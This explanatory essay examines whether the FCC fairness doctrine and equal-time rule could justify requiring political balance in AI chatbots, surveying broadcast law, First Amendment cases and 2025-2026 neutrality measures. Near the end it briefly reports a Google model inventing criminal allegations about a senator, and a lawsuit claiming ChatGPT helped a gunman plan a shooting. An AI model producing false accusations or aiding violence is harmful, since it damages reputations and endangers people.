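# The FCC fairness doctrine as a precedent for political balance in AI chatbots

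## What did the fairness doctrine and the equal-time rule require?

The fairness doctrine was a policy of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses radio and television stations. From 1949 to 1987, it required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to air contrasting views on them. People often confuse it with the equal-time rule, a separate law passed by Congress that covers candidates for office and is still in force. Both now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence because American officials and legislators are pressing AI companies to make chatbots politically neutral, and broadcasting is the main American example of a government agency policing political balance in a private medium.

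### The fairness doctrine, 1941 to 1967

The fairness doctrine grew out of a stricter FCC position on editorials. In the 1930s WAAB, a Boston radio station, aired editorials about politicians its owner liked or disliked, and a former employee set up a company called Mayflower Broadcasting to compete for its licence. The FCC let WAAB keep the licence in 1941, after the owner swore that the editorials had stopped in 1938 and would not resume. The FCC wrote in its decision that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate". It never turned that remark into a formal rule, but stations read it as a ban on editorials.

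Broadcasters complained that they did not know what they could say. The FCC held eight days of hearings in 1948 and in June 1949 issued a report, *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, which became the founding text of the fairness doctrine. Owners could now take sides on the air, provided that their stations also gave the public other views. So the FCC gave up on neutral speakers and asked for balance across a station's output. (A demand that a chatbot hold no political opinions is closer to the Mayflower remark than to the fairness doctrine.)

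The fairness doctrine required stations to cover disputed public questions, so a station could not comply by avoiding politics. But the FCC hardly ever enforced this duty. In a well-known exception, it found in 1976 that WHAR, a radio station in Clarksburg, West Virginia, had neglected strip mining, an issue of obvious local importance. Representative Patsy Mink, who was sponsoring a bill on strip mining, had brought the complaint.

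Nearly all the disputes were about the duty to air contrasting views, and stations had wide latitude in how they met it. The owner chose the issues, the speakers and the format, which could be a news report, a panel discussion or a guest editorial. The two sides did not need equal airtime, and a single programme could be entirely one-sided if the station's programming as a whole made up for it. No member of the public had a general right to appear. Someone who complained to the FCC had to name the issue and give grounds for believing that the station had left out the other side across its schedule. The FCC then considered whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, which is a much easier test to pass than whether the coverage was fair. If the station failed, the FCC usually ordered it to air more of the missing view, but it could also refuse to renew the station's licence.

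The FCC refined the fairness doctrine in a 1963 ruling known as *Cullman*. If a station had aired one side of an issue in a paid programme, it could not leave out the other side for lack of a sponsor and had to provide the time free if nobody would pay.

The FCC applied all this case by case until 1967, when it wrote two specific duties into its regulations:

- The personal attack rule applied when someone on the air, while discussing a controversial issue, impugned the honesty, integrity or character of a particular person or group. Within a week the station had to notify the target, send a script, tape or accurate summary, and offer a reasonable chance to reply on the air. Newscasts, news interviews and on-the-spot news coverage were exempt, as were attacks by candidates and attacks on foreign public figures.
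- The political editorial rule applied when a station endorsed or opposed a candidate. It had 24 hours to notify the candidates on the losing end of the editorial and to offer them or their spokespeople time to respond. For editorials just before an election the notice had to come early enough for a reply.

These rules gave stations much less discretion than the general doctrine, which let them choose who would present the opposing view. After a personal attack, a station had to let the person attacked respond. The Supreme Court upheld both the general doctrine and these rules in *Red Lion v. FCC* in 1969.

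### The equal-time rule

The equal-time rule is older than the fairness doctrine. Congress put it in the Radio Act of 1927 and carried it over into Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. If a station lets a legally qualified candidate for public office "use" its facilities, it must give an equal opportunity to every other legally qualified candidate for the same office. In a May notice, the FCC (2026) explains equal opportunity as "comparable time and placement". If a candidate got a free half-hour in the evening, a rival can have a free half-hour with a similar audience, and if the candidate bought an advertisement, a rival can buy one on the same terms.

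Freedom Forum's *What Is the Equal Opportunities Rule?* explains that a station owes time only to rivals who request it, and that FCC rules give them seven days to ask. The station may not censor what a candidate says. "Use" covers most appearances of a candidate's recognisable voice or picture, even in entertainment, so stations kept Ronald Reagan's old films off the air while he was running for president.

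In early 1959 the FCC extended the equal-time rule to ordinary news coverage. It held that Lar Daly, a perennial candidate running for mayor of Chicago, could claim equal time because stations had shown the incumbent in news clips. Applied consistently, this ruling would have made it hard to report on any campaign with many candidates. Within months, Congress amended Section 315 to exempt four kinds of programme: bona fide newscasts, bona fide news interviews, news documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental to the subject, and on-the-spot coverage of news events. In 1975 the FCC interpreted the exemption for news events to cover many candidate debates.

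In the same amendment, Congress wrote that the new exemptions did not relieve broadcasters of the duty to afford "reasonable opportunity for the discussion of conflicting views on issues of public ...", which is very nearly the fairness doctrine. For 27 years, it remained unsettled whether Congress had made the doctrine law or had only acknowledged a policy that the FCC was free to change.

Suppose that in 1980 a television station gives a candidate for mayor thirty free minutes for an evening speech, then airs an hour-long programme in which every guest opposes a new sales tax. Under the equal-time rule, each rival candidate can claim thirty free minutes at a comparable hour and use them however they like, without editing by the station. Under the fairness doctrine, supporters of the tax cannot demand any airtime. The station must give its audience some reasonable coverage of the case for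 the tax, but it chooses the time and the speaker, and its news last month may already have met the requirement. If a guest called the tax's sponsor a crook, the sponsor could probably claim a reply under the personal attack rule. A station that aired the same programmes today would still have to give the rival candidates time if they asked, but it would not have to present the case for the tax or air the sponsor's reply.

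### How the FCC dropped the doctrine

By the 1980s the FCC's leadership had turned against the fairness doctrine. Its chairman, Mark Fowler, was a communications lawyer who had worked on Reagan's presidential campaigns. Under him, a 1985 FCC report concluded that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues, worked against the public interest and was hard to reconcile with the First Amendment. The FCC still enforced the doctrine because it could not tell whether Congress had made it binding in 1959.

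In 1986, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, a case about teletext, an early service that sent pages of text over the television signal. Judge Robert Bork, joined by Antonin Scalia, held that the 1959 amendment had not written the fairness doctrine into the statute. If that was right, the FCC could abandon the doctrine without waiting for Congress.

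The Syracuse Peace Council, an activist group in New York State, complained about WTVH, a Syracuse television station that ran advertisements in favour of a nuclear power plant. In 1984 the FCC found that the station had broken the fairness doctrine. The station's owner, Meredith Corporation, argued that the doctrine was unconstitutional, but the FCC declined to address the argument. In January 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC could not punish a company while ignoring its constitutional defence, and sent the case back.

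Congress tried to act before the FCC by passing a bill that would have made the fairness doctrine a statute, but Reagan vetoed it in June 1987. On August 4, the FCC decided the returned case, now called *Syracuse Peace Council*, by a vote of 4–0. It threw out the finding against WTVH and stopped enforcing the doctrine altogether. It concluded that the doctrine inhibited the coverage it was meant to promote and that the number of media outlets no longer justified it.

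The Peace Council appealed and lost in February 1989. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's withdrawal of the doctrine on administrative grounds, accepting the agency's judgment that the doctrine no longer served the public interest. It expressly did not decide whether the doctrine was constitutional, and no court ever held it unconstitutional. Congress tried again to revive the doctrine in 1991, but the effort stalled when President George H. W. Bush threatened a veto.

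Two parts of the policy, the personal attack and political editorial rules, stayed in force until October 2000, when the D.C. Circuit ordered their repeal after years of FCC delay in justifying them. In August 2011 the FCC deleted the policy's last remaining wording from its rulebook as a formality.

### The equal-time rule and talk shows in 2026

The equal-time rule outlasted the fairness doctrine because the FCC can drop its own policies but cannot repeal an act of Congress. Courts have also left the rule in place. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge from William Branch, a Sacramento television reporter who wanted to run for a town council without his station having to give his opponents free airtime.

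The scope of the exemption for news interviews has changed over the years. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), the FCC confined it to traditional news programmes in the 1960s and 1970s, then began to loosen it in 1984 by exempting *Donahue*, a syndicated talk show. In 2002, FCC staff extended the exemption to *The View*, ABC's daytime panel show. In 2006, the FCC exempted the interview portions of *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*, where Arnold Schwarzenegger had appeared while running for governor of California. According to the Elias Law Group, a firm that represents Democrats, broadcasters relied on that decision for nearly two decades.

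On January 21, 2026, the FCC (2026) issued guidance that removed much of this assurance. The agency told television stations that programming "motivated by partisan purposes" must comply with the equal-time rule. It also said that the 2006 decision applied only to the facts of that case, and that it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify for the exemption, according to *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Stations that wanted certainty could petition for a ruling.

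*The View* became the test case after James Talarico, a Texas Democrat then running for the US Senate, appeared on it. According to a second Wiley alert, *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies*, the FCC asked KTRK, ABC's station in Houston, whether it had logged the appearance in its public file and whether the show was a news interview programme. On March 26 it directed the station to petition for a ruling. KTRK and ABC did so on May 7, relying on the 2002 exemption. The FCC then invited public comment on whether the show qualifies, whether the equal-time statute is constitutional, and whether the show's producers choose guests for newsworthiness or to help or hurt candidates.

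The question about motive has a basis in precedent. The FCC's notice quotes rulings from 1975 and 1992 that withhold the exemption from programmes designed for a candidate's advantage. But the FCC also had a practice of trusting broadcasters' news judgment, whereas the 2026 guidance in effect puts the burden on the broadcaster. The FCC can easily compare minutes and time slots, but deciding whether a talk show has a partisan purpose requires it to judge the show's politics, which it had mostly stopped doing when it dropped the fairness doctrine. ABC objected on these lines in its *Reply Comments* in July, accusing the agency of deciding which programmes are legitimate news and of making the rest give airtime to "guests they never chose to feature". By then the docket had drawn nearly 80,000 comments, most of them supporting ABC, according to an FCC document that is sharply critical of the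 agency's leadership.

The FCC seems not to have ruled since. Sean Hannity's website published *FCC Poised to Rule ABC's “The View” Is Not a News Program* on July 16, but coverage of the dispute in late November mentioned no such ruling. By then a ruling mattered less in practice, because *The View* had stopped hosting candidates in the months before the election, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). ABC had also put Jimmy Kimmel's late-night interview with Talarico on YouTube instead of on television. The FCC's notice states that the equal-time regulations do not apply to cable channels "or other forms of distribution", and nothing in Section 315 applies to a chatbot.

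A related dispute did reach a judge. In April 2026 the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply early for licence renewal, a power it had not used in more than half a century (Reason, *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses*, 2026). The agency cited ABC's diversity practices. The order came shortly after a joke by Jimmy Kimmel had infuriated President Trump, and ABC sued in August (Noveck, *Jimmy Kimmel feud with Trump escalates to ABC suing the FCC*, 2026). On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan halted the review, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech. But she refused to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" against ABC's editorial choices because the network had not specified what other threats it meant (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*). Her order therefore appears to leave the FCC free to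 rule on *The View*.

### How a chatbot comes to lean one way

The origins of a chatbot's slant are less obvious than those of a broadcaster's, which comes from the people who choose guests and write scripts. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which fragment is likely to come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. If the writers of that text usually discuss a tax in the language of its supporters, the model will tend to do the same. The company's staff decide which sources to include and which to filter out, but they don't pick these associations one by one.

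In the next stage, post-training, developers shape how the model answers. Typically, people write sample answers, and raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict the raters' preferences, and its scores guide further training of the chatbot. Many developers also write principles and have a model grade answers against them. During post-training, a company decides whether its chatbot will give an opinion on abortion, which claims it will treat as established, and what it will refuse to write.

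Small leanings can grow at this stage. If 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that calls a tax fair, such answers score slightly higher on average. Training a model to maximise its score then pushes it towards giving them nearly every time, rather than 60 per cent of the time. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, but this only reduces the effect.

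Operator instructions come last. An operator is a business that builds a product on the model, and it can place standing instructions ahead of every conversation, usually where the user can't see them. These might tell the model to "present both sides of political questions" or to "promote our candidate", and the operator can change them in minutes without retraining the model. The user's wording and any web pages the chatbot looks up also affect the answer. Two people who ask the same model about the same tax may well get different answers, and it can be hard to say whether the developer, the operator or the user caused the difference.

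### How American courts sort rules about speech

The outcome of a First Amendment challenge to a speech rule depends in large part on whether the rule is based on what the speaker says. For example, a city's limit on loudspeaker volume after ten at night is content-neutral because it applies whatever the speaker is saying. Courts uphold such a rule if it is narrowly tailored to a significant government interest and leaves people other ways to communicate their message.

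If the city instead bans loudspeaker talk about taxes, the rule is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, which means it survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Most such rules fail. The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town that set different size limits for different kinds of sign, that good intentions do not exempt a content-based rule from strict scrutiny. If the city bans only loudspeaker talk against the tax, that is viewpoint discrimination, which is almost always unconstitutional.

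The same principles cover compelled speech, in which the government makes a private party say or carry something. Courts generally treat an order to add a message as content-based because it changes what the speaker says, but they are more lenient about requirements to disclose plain facts in advertising. They also protect editorial discretion, a speaker's choice of what to include, leave out and emphasise.

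The fairness doctrine was viewpoint-neutral on its face, because a conservative station and a liberal one owed the same duty. But it was content-based, because the FCC could not apply it without deciding whether a subject was controversial and which views a station had already aired. A newspaper under the same duty would have had a very strong constitutional claim, but broadcasters did not, because *Red Lion* had subjected broadcast regulation to a looser standard.

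## Why could broadcasters be made to give both sides, and does the reasoning reach chatbots?

The fairness doctrine reached the Supreme Court through a dispute over a fifteen-minute radio programme. On November 27, 1964, WGCB, the Red Lion Broadcasting Company's station in Pennsylvania, aired an episode of *Christian Crusade* by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican who had just lost the presidential election. He said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook demanded free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ruled that WGCB had to give him the time whether or not he paid for it.

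Cook had some help. The Democratic National Committee, which had been using fairness complaints against conservative broadcasters, assisted with his legal costs.

While the case was under way, the FCC wrote its personal attack and political editorial rules, and broadcasters challenged those too. One appeals court upheld the order against WGCB and another struck down the new rules. The U.S. Supreme Court decided both cases in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), and all seven justices who took part sided with the FCC in each.

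### The argument in *Red Lion*

Justice Byron White's opinion accepted that the First Amendment covers broadcasting, but held that a new medium's characteristics can justify a different standard. His argument has five premises:

1. Frequencies are scarce. Stations that share a frequency drown each other out, so if a hundred people want to broadcast and there are ten frequencies, most of them have to stay off the air.
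2. The government therefore has to license stations. A licence is a temporary privilege, and its holder has no better constitutional claim to the frequency than the people the government turned away.
3. A licensee is partly a trustee for those people, a "proxy or fiduciary" who can have a duty to air views that would otherwise go unheard. The government could have made several speakers share each frequency by the day or the week, and White thought that an occasional reply was a milder demand.
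4. The rights of viewers and listeners come before those of broadcasters.
5. Nobody had shown a chilling effect. Broadcasters warned that they would drop controversial subjects, but White called this "at best speculative". The networks had not said they would cut their coverage, and the FCC could insist on it if they did.

White added that the Court could reconsider whether the rules were constitutional if experience showed that they reduced "the volume and quality of coverage". He also said it would be more serious if the FCC stopped a station from airing its own views, or if the official government view came to dominate broadcasting. So even for radio and television, *Red Lion* did not give the government unlimited control over political content.

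### Would *Red Lion* survive today?

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, but in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984) it acknowledged growing criticism of the scarcity rationale. It declined to reconsider the rationale without a signal from Congress or the FCC that technology had changed enough to warrant doing so, and it repeated White's proviso. The FCC arguably gave that signal when it dropped the doctrine in 1987, but the court that heard the resulting appeal did not address the point.

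Judge Bork made the best-known objection to the scarcity argument in the 1986 teletext case. He wrote that all economic goods are scarce, including newsprint and delivery trucks, and that nobody thinks a shortage of newsprint lets the government supervise newspapers. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned *Red Lion* in a 2009 case about swearing on television, and in 2026 broadcasters argued that the present Court would overrule it. Overruling *Red Lion* would also endanger the equal-time rule, because White found that rule "indistinguishable" in constitutional principle from the personal attack and political editorial rules.

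Part of the defence is in White's opinion. When broadcasters argued that frequencies were no longer so scarce, White replied that established stations had their audiences and network ties because the government had originally chosen them over their competitors, and that they would keep this advantage even if new frequencies opened up. A station also has an exclusive right to its frequency, which the government enforces against anyone else who transmits on it, while buying newsprint gives a newspaper no comparable right. This seems a better answer to Bork than counting channels.

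The proviso is probably the weaker point. A revived fairness doctrine would have to overcome the FCC's 1985 conclusion that the old one had discouraged coverage. But lower courts must follow *Red Lion* in broadcasting cases until the Supreme Court overrules it.

### The premises applied to chatbots

A chatbot needs no broadcast frequency, so OpenAI or Google can operate one without interfering with anyone else's or preventing others from speaking. Someone who dislikes all the commercial chatbots can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on their own hardware.

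Chatbot companies also have no licence to which the government could attach a duty of balance. Congress could create one, perhaps as a safety measure, but *Red Lion* would probably still not apply, because Justice White's reasoning started from a physical problem that he thought only licensing could solve. If a licence were enough by itself to justify the duty, the government could gain control over the politics of any medium, including newspapers, by requiring its owners to apply for one.

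Without scarcity and licensing, it is hard to see for whom a chatbot company would be a trustee. The remedy doesn't transfer well either. WGCB had a broadcast schedule, so it could air Hargis uncut and give Cook a slot later in the week. A chatbot has no such schedule and can argue for a tax with one user while arguing against it with another, so a balance rule would have to regulate the answers themselves, which is more intrusive than requiring a reply slot.

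The premise about listeners applies best to chatbots. People use them to learn about public affairs, and a slant they don't notice could mislead many of them. Unlike a WGCB listener, a user can ask for the other side, but first has to suspect that the answer left something out. The legal difficulty is that since 1969 courts have relied on listeners' rights mostly to stop governments from restricting speech, and much less often to let governments reshape it.

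White was less worried about chilling effects because the FCC had the power to make stations cover public issues. A chatbot company that feared penalties for unbalanced answers could train its model to decline political questions, and no agency has the power to order the company to have its model answer them.

### The argument from concentration

The best case for extending *Red Lion* to chatbots relies on economic power rather than scarce frequencies. Training a leading model takes so much computing that only a few companies can afford it. A chatbot also usually gives one answer, whereas a search engine traditionally returned links to competing sources. If a handful of companies supply most of those answers, the public may come to depend on them about as heavily as listeners in 1964 depended on their local stations.

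*Red Lion* leaves some room for applying its reasoning to chatbots. Justice White wrote that the First Amendment is no sanctuary for "unlimited private censorship operating in a medium not open to all". In his last footnote, he left two arguments undecided. One was that economic scarcity could justify the fairness doctrine even if technical scarcity ended. The other was that Congress may increase the number of voices the public hears even without scarcity.

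In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, demanded that the *Miami Herald* print his replies to its editorials against him, as a state law required. His claim was much like Cook's in *Red Lion*. His side argued that a few owners now controlled the press and could manipulate public opinion. The Supreme Court discussed that argument for six pages, with some sympathy, but unanimously struck down the law because editors decide what goes into a newspaper. The opinion did not mention *Red Lion*. If both decisions are right, the difference must lie in the broadcaster's licence and frequency rather than market power, because the *Herald* had plenty of that too.

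Even a monopoly does not clearly change the result. In 1986 the Court ruled against an order requiring Pacific Gas & Electric, a regulated utility, to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. The order was meant to expose customers to a wider range of views.

*Turner v. FCC* (1994) is more helpful to the case for extension. Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. The Court refused to apply *Red Lion* because cable lacked broadcasting's physical limits, and a dysfunctional market alone was not enough. But it reviewed the requirement under a less demanding standard than strict scrutiny, and upheld it in 1997. A cable company controlled the wire into the home and could have cut off local stations, which Congress wanted to preserve for households without cable. By analogy, a law requiring phone manufacturers to let customers choose among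 rival chatbots would have a reasonable chance in court. It would address market concentration without dictating chatbots' answers on subjects such as abortion.

*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) settled how the broadcasting cases apply to the internet in general. The government defended a ban on sending indecent material to minors online partly by citing its broader powers over broadcasting. The Court replied that the internet was not a scarce medium, and that the broadcasting cases gave no reason to protect online speech less than print. That ruling is the starting point for deciding whether the broadcasting cases apply to a chatbot on a website.

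### What *Moody* decided about balance

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media companies from suppressing political views. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Its sponsor complained of "West Coast oligarchs" silencing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained why the Texas law was likely to fail when applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

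Kagan's reasoning is the biggest obstacle to a fairness doctrine for chatbots. A company that selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards exercises editorial discretion, and the government may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinion. Texas said it was only preventing viewpoint discrimination, but Kagan answered that the First Amendment forbids such discrimination by governments, not by private speakers. She did not need strict scrutiny, because even the more lenient test requires a law to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and correcting the mix of private speech does not qualify. She distinguished *Turner* because Congress had been trying to save an industry rather than rebalance opinion.

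The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff takes the decision as a sign that the Court will not set different rules for speech online and offline. The decision is a little weaker as precedent than that suggests. Justice Thomas objected that the discussion of Facebook and YouTube was unnecessary to the outcome and therefore not binding. He also urged lower courts to consider the law of common carriers, businesses such as railways that must serve everyone. Such a duty might stop a chatbot company from refusing customers over their politics, but it would not obviously govern the content of the chatbot's answers.

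The law professor Eric Goldman (2024) predicted that the litigation would take more years, and so far it has. According to Masnick and Gellis of the blog Techdirt, Judge Robert Hinkle refused in June 2026 to decide the Florida case without a trial, though he again reasoned that the First Amendment protects content moderation.

### What *Moody* left open about algorithms

Kagan confined her reasoning to feeds that apply a company's own content standards, and in a footnote she set aside feeds whose algorithms respond solely to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a concurrence that if people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write a program to find them, the program carries out their choice and the First Amendment protects that choice. She was less sure about a company that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a large language model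 decide what that means, because a human being may not have made an expressive choice.

Tom McBrien's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online* (2024) reads the decision as protecting little beyond the enforcement of a platform's published guidelines. McBrien is a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. A federal court in San Jose seems to have drawn a similar line in August 2026. According to a critical account in Techdirt, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the court treated a platform's blocking of speech as protected and its recommendations as unprotected.

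A chatbot has features of both kinds of system. It resembles Barrett's program for removing posts when its developer writes a principle such as "give no personal opinion on abortion" and trains the model to follow it. It is more like the feeds that Kagan set aside when the model has just learned to write whatever users rate highly. A law requiring political balance would override both the written principles and the learned behavior, so even McBrien's narrow reading would probably give developers some protection against it.

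### Is a chatbot's answer speech, and whose?

All these precedents are about speech. If a chatbot's answers are not speech, a government could regulate them much as it regulates other products, and would hardly need to rely on *Red Lion* to require balance.

The best-known case on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because its users have a right to receive the characters' speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage of the case. She wrote that the company had compared its app with video games and social media without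 explaining how they were alike, and that output had to be expressive to count as speech. She also cited Barrett's doubts about large language models. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order.

Critics quickly attacked the ruling. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that speech means stringing words together, and that Barrett's concurrence is not the law. He thought the sensible question was who the speaker is, and that the defendants had avoided it. By relying on listeners' rights, they did not have to say whether they published the characters' words. This kept other defences open in areas such as defamation, but it meant they gave up some of their strongest constitutional arguments. Any AI company that wants the protection the *Miami Herald* got faces the same trade-off, since it may have to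 accept that its chatbot's words are its own.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, urged an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called Conway's approach "unduly narrow and dismissive" and warned that early rulings on a new technology can have lasting effects. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the conservative think tank AEI, was also critical.

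Corbin Barthold (2026), then at the think tank TechFreedom, argued in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is protected speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is a government that decides which answers AI may give. He expanded on this in September at a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), by then as a lawyer for NetChoice, the trade association that had brought *Moody*. He began with users, arguing that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him and the same right to read what a chatbot writes. He added that they also have a right to the tools of speech, which is why a state can't target a newspaper by taxing its ink. Finally, he argued that developers make expressive choices about training data, humour and how firmly a model should contradict its user.

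Daniel Lyons, a law professor at Boston College, also favours protection, while the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, opposes it. The sceptical argument in *Garcia* was that speech requires someone who intends to express something. A chatbot has no First Amendment rights of its own, and its developer does not know what it will write next. The argument has some force for a fictional character's improvised remarks to a teenager, but less for a company's policy on political questions, which people discussed, wrote down and trained the model to follow.

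Some supporters of more regulation accept part of the case for First Amendment protection. Megan Iorio of EPIC told the September panel that much of what developers do is not expressive, but also that officials who want to control which viewpoints people get from AI are probably the largest First Amendment danger. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Branum, an advocate of protection, said that if output is unprotected, nothing stops a government from, for example, ordering chatbots to recognise only two genders.

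The constitutional question depends on whose speech a chatbot's answer is. If it is the developer's, an order to include the opposing view is compelled speech, and *Tornillo* is the obvious precedent. If the First Amendment protects only the user's right to receive information, a ban on certain answers would clearly violate it, but an order to add the other side would be harder to attack, because the user would still get everything the chatbot would otherwise have written. Operators may also have a claim. For example, a campaign that instructs a chatbot to promote its candidate could object strongly to a rule requiring the chatbot to present the opponent's case.

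No appeals court appears to have decided any of this by early December 2026. The argument continues in a suit against OpenAI by a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting, and in October she told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling in her favour would not necessarily help a government that wants to require political balance. The court could treat ChatGPT's answers as speech and still hold OpenAI liable, because the First Amendment gives little protection to speech that knowingly helps someone commit a crime.

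## Which measures now press chatbots to be neutral, and how do they compare?

Since 2025, American officials have tried four main ways of making chatbots politically neutral. President Trump set conditions on what federal agencies may buy, Missouri's attorney general sent threatening letters, and a senator drafted a bill that would require audits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed to treat hidden political aims as deception. Each approach raises a different First Amendment problem.

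### The federal government as a buyer

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It requires large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness includes acknowledging uncertainty. Neutrality means that the developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a dogma to keep out, and lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

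Supporters of these measures point to Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 drew America's Founding Fathers as black women and Nazi soldiers as racially diverse. *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, argues that people noticed only because the pictures contradicted basic history. Similar steering in an answer about tax policy would be much harder to spot. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise evidence has an interest in avoiding such steering.

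Vendors can comply with the order fairly easily by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for example by sharing its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and owe the cost of removing its system. In June 2026 the government proposed a standard clause that would require models to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) described the clause as still pending at the end of July.

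The government has wide freedom as a buyer. An agency that commissions a pamphlet, for example, can decide its contents. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups that strongly oppose the FTC's proposal, concede in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

The limit comes from a 2013 Supreme Court case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because it regulated what the groups said outside the government-funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency could order a version of ChatGPT that declines to rank politicians, but it could not make the contract conditional on OpenAI giving the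 public the same answers.

In practice the two are hard to separate. The proposed clause covers how the contractor develops the model, and a company that sells one underlying model to all its customers may find it cheaper to retrain that model than to maintain a second. A court would probably want evidence that the government was aiming at the public product. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, which the other three measures would do.

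### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about how chatbots had responded when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Of the six chatbots asked, three had put Trump last and one had refused to answer. Bailey argued that the companies present their chatbots as sources of fact, that ranking Trump last was plainly wrong given his support for Israel, and that misleading consumers this way could violate Missouri's consumer protection law. He demanded internal documents about how the companies shape answers and suggested that they might lose their federal immunity from lawsuits over content that other people create.

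The objection to the letters is that they are jawboning. The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association after a school shooting in 2018. According to the NRA, she also told Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if the NRA could prove it. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade people, but they may not threaten legal trouble to suppress it. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

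Bailey's letters do badly on that test. He had the power to sue, he mentioned a serious legal consequence, and he was objecting to an opinion. His best defence is that an attorney general may investigate a suspected fraud before he can prove it, but his main evidence of fraud was the ranking itself. Missouri had also recently accused the Biden administration of jawboning social media companies, in a case that the Supreme Court dismissed in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

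No lawsuit against the four companies appears to have followed, and Bailey left for the FBI in September 2025. The letters may still have had an effect, because a company can quietly train its chatbot to refuse such questions without outsiders knowing why. *Vullo* also helps only a company that is willing to sue. Even after the NRA won, an appeals court held in July 2025 that it could not collect damages from Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A broadcaster that lost a fairness case at least received a reasoned decision that it could appeal.

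### Yearly audits for viewpoint discrimination

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of a broad AI bill in March 2026. One part would require yearly outside audits of high-risk AI systems for viewpoint discrimination. Blackburn applies that constitutional term to private companies rather than to governments. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of the draft.

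Blackburn has a personal grievance, which Burtell and Mahmood recount. In late 2025 one of Google's models answered a question about her by inventing criminal allegations set during an election campaign she never ran. Google soon withdrew the model from the product that had given the answer. A false accusation is mainly a matter for defamation law and does not show a political slant by itself. Burtell and Mahmood also cite broader evidence, including a study in which 23 of 24 models leaned left on political questionnaires. They want Congress to make developers publish their intended values and test results, but not to dictate "where AI companies set the ideological dial". An audit could fit that approach if the law required only publication.

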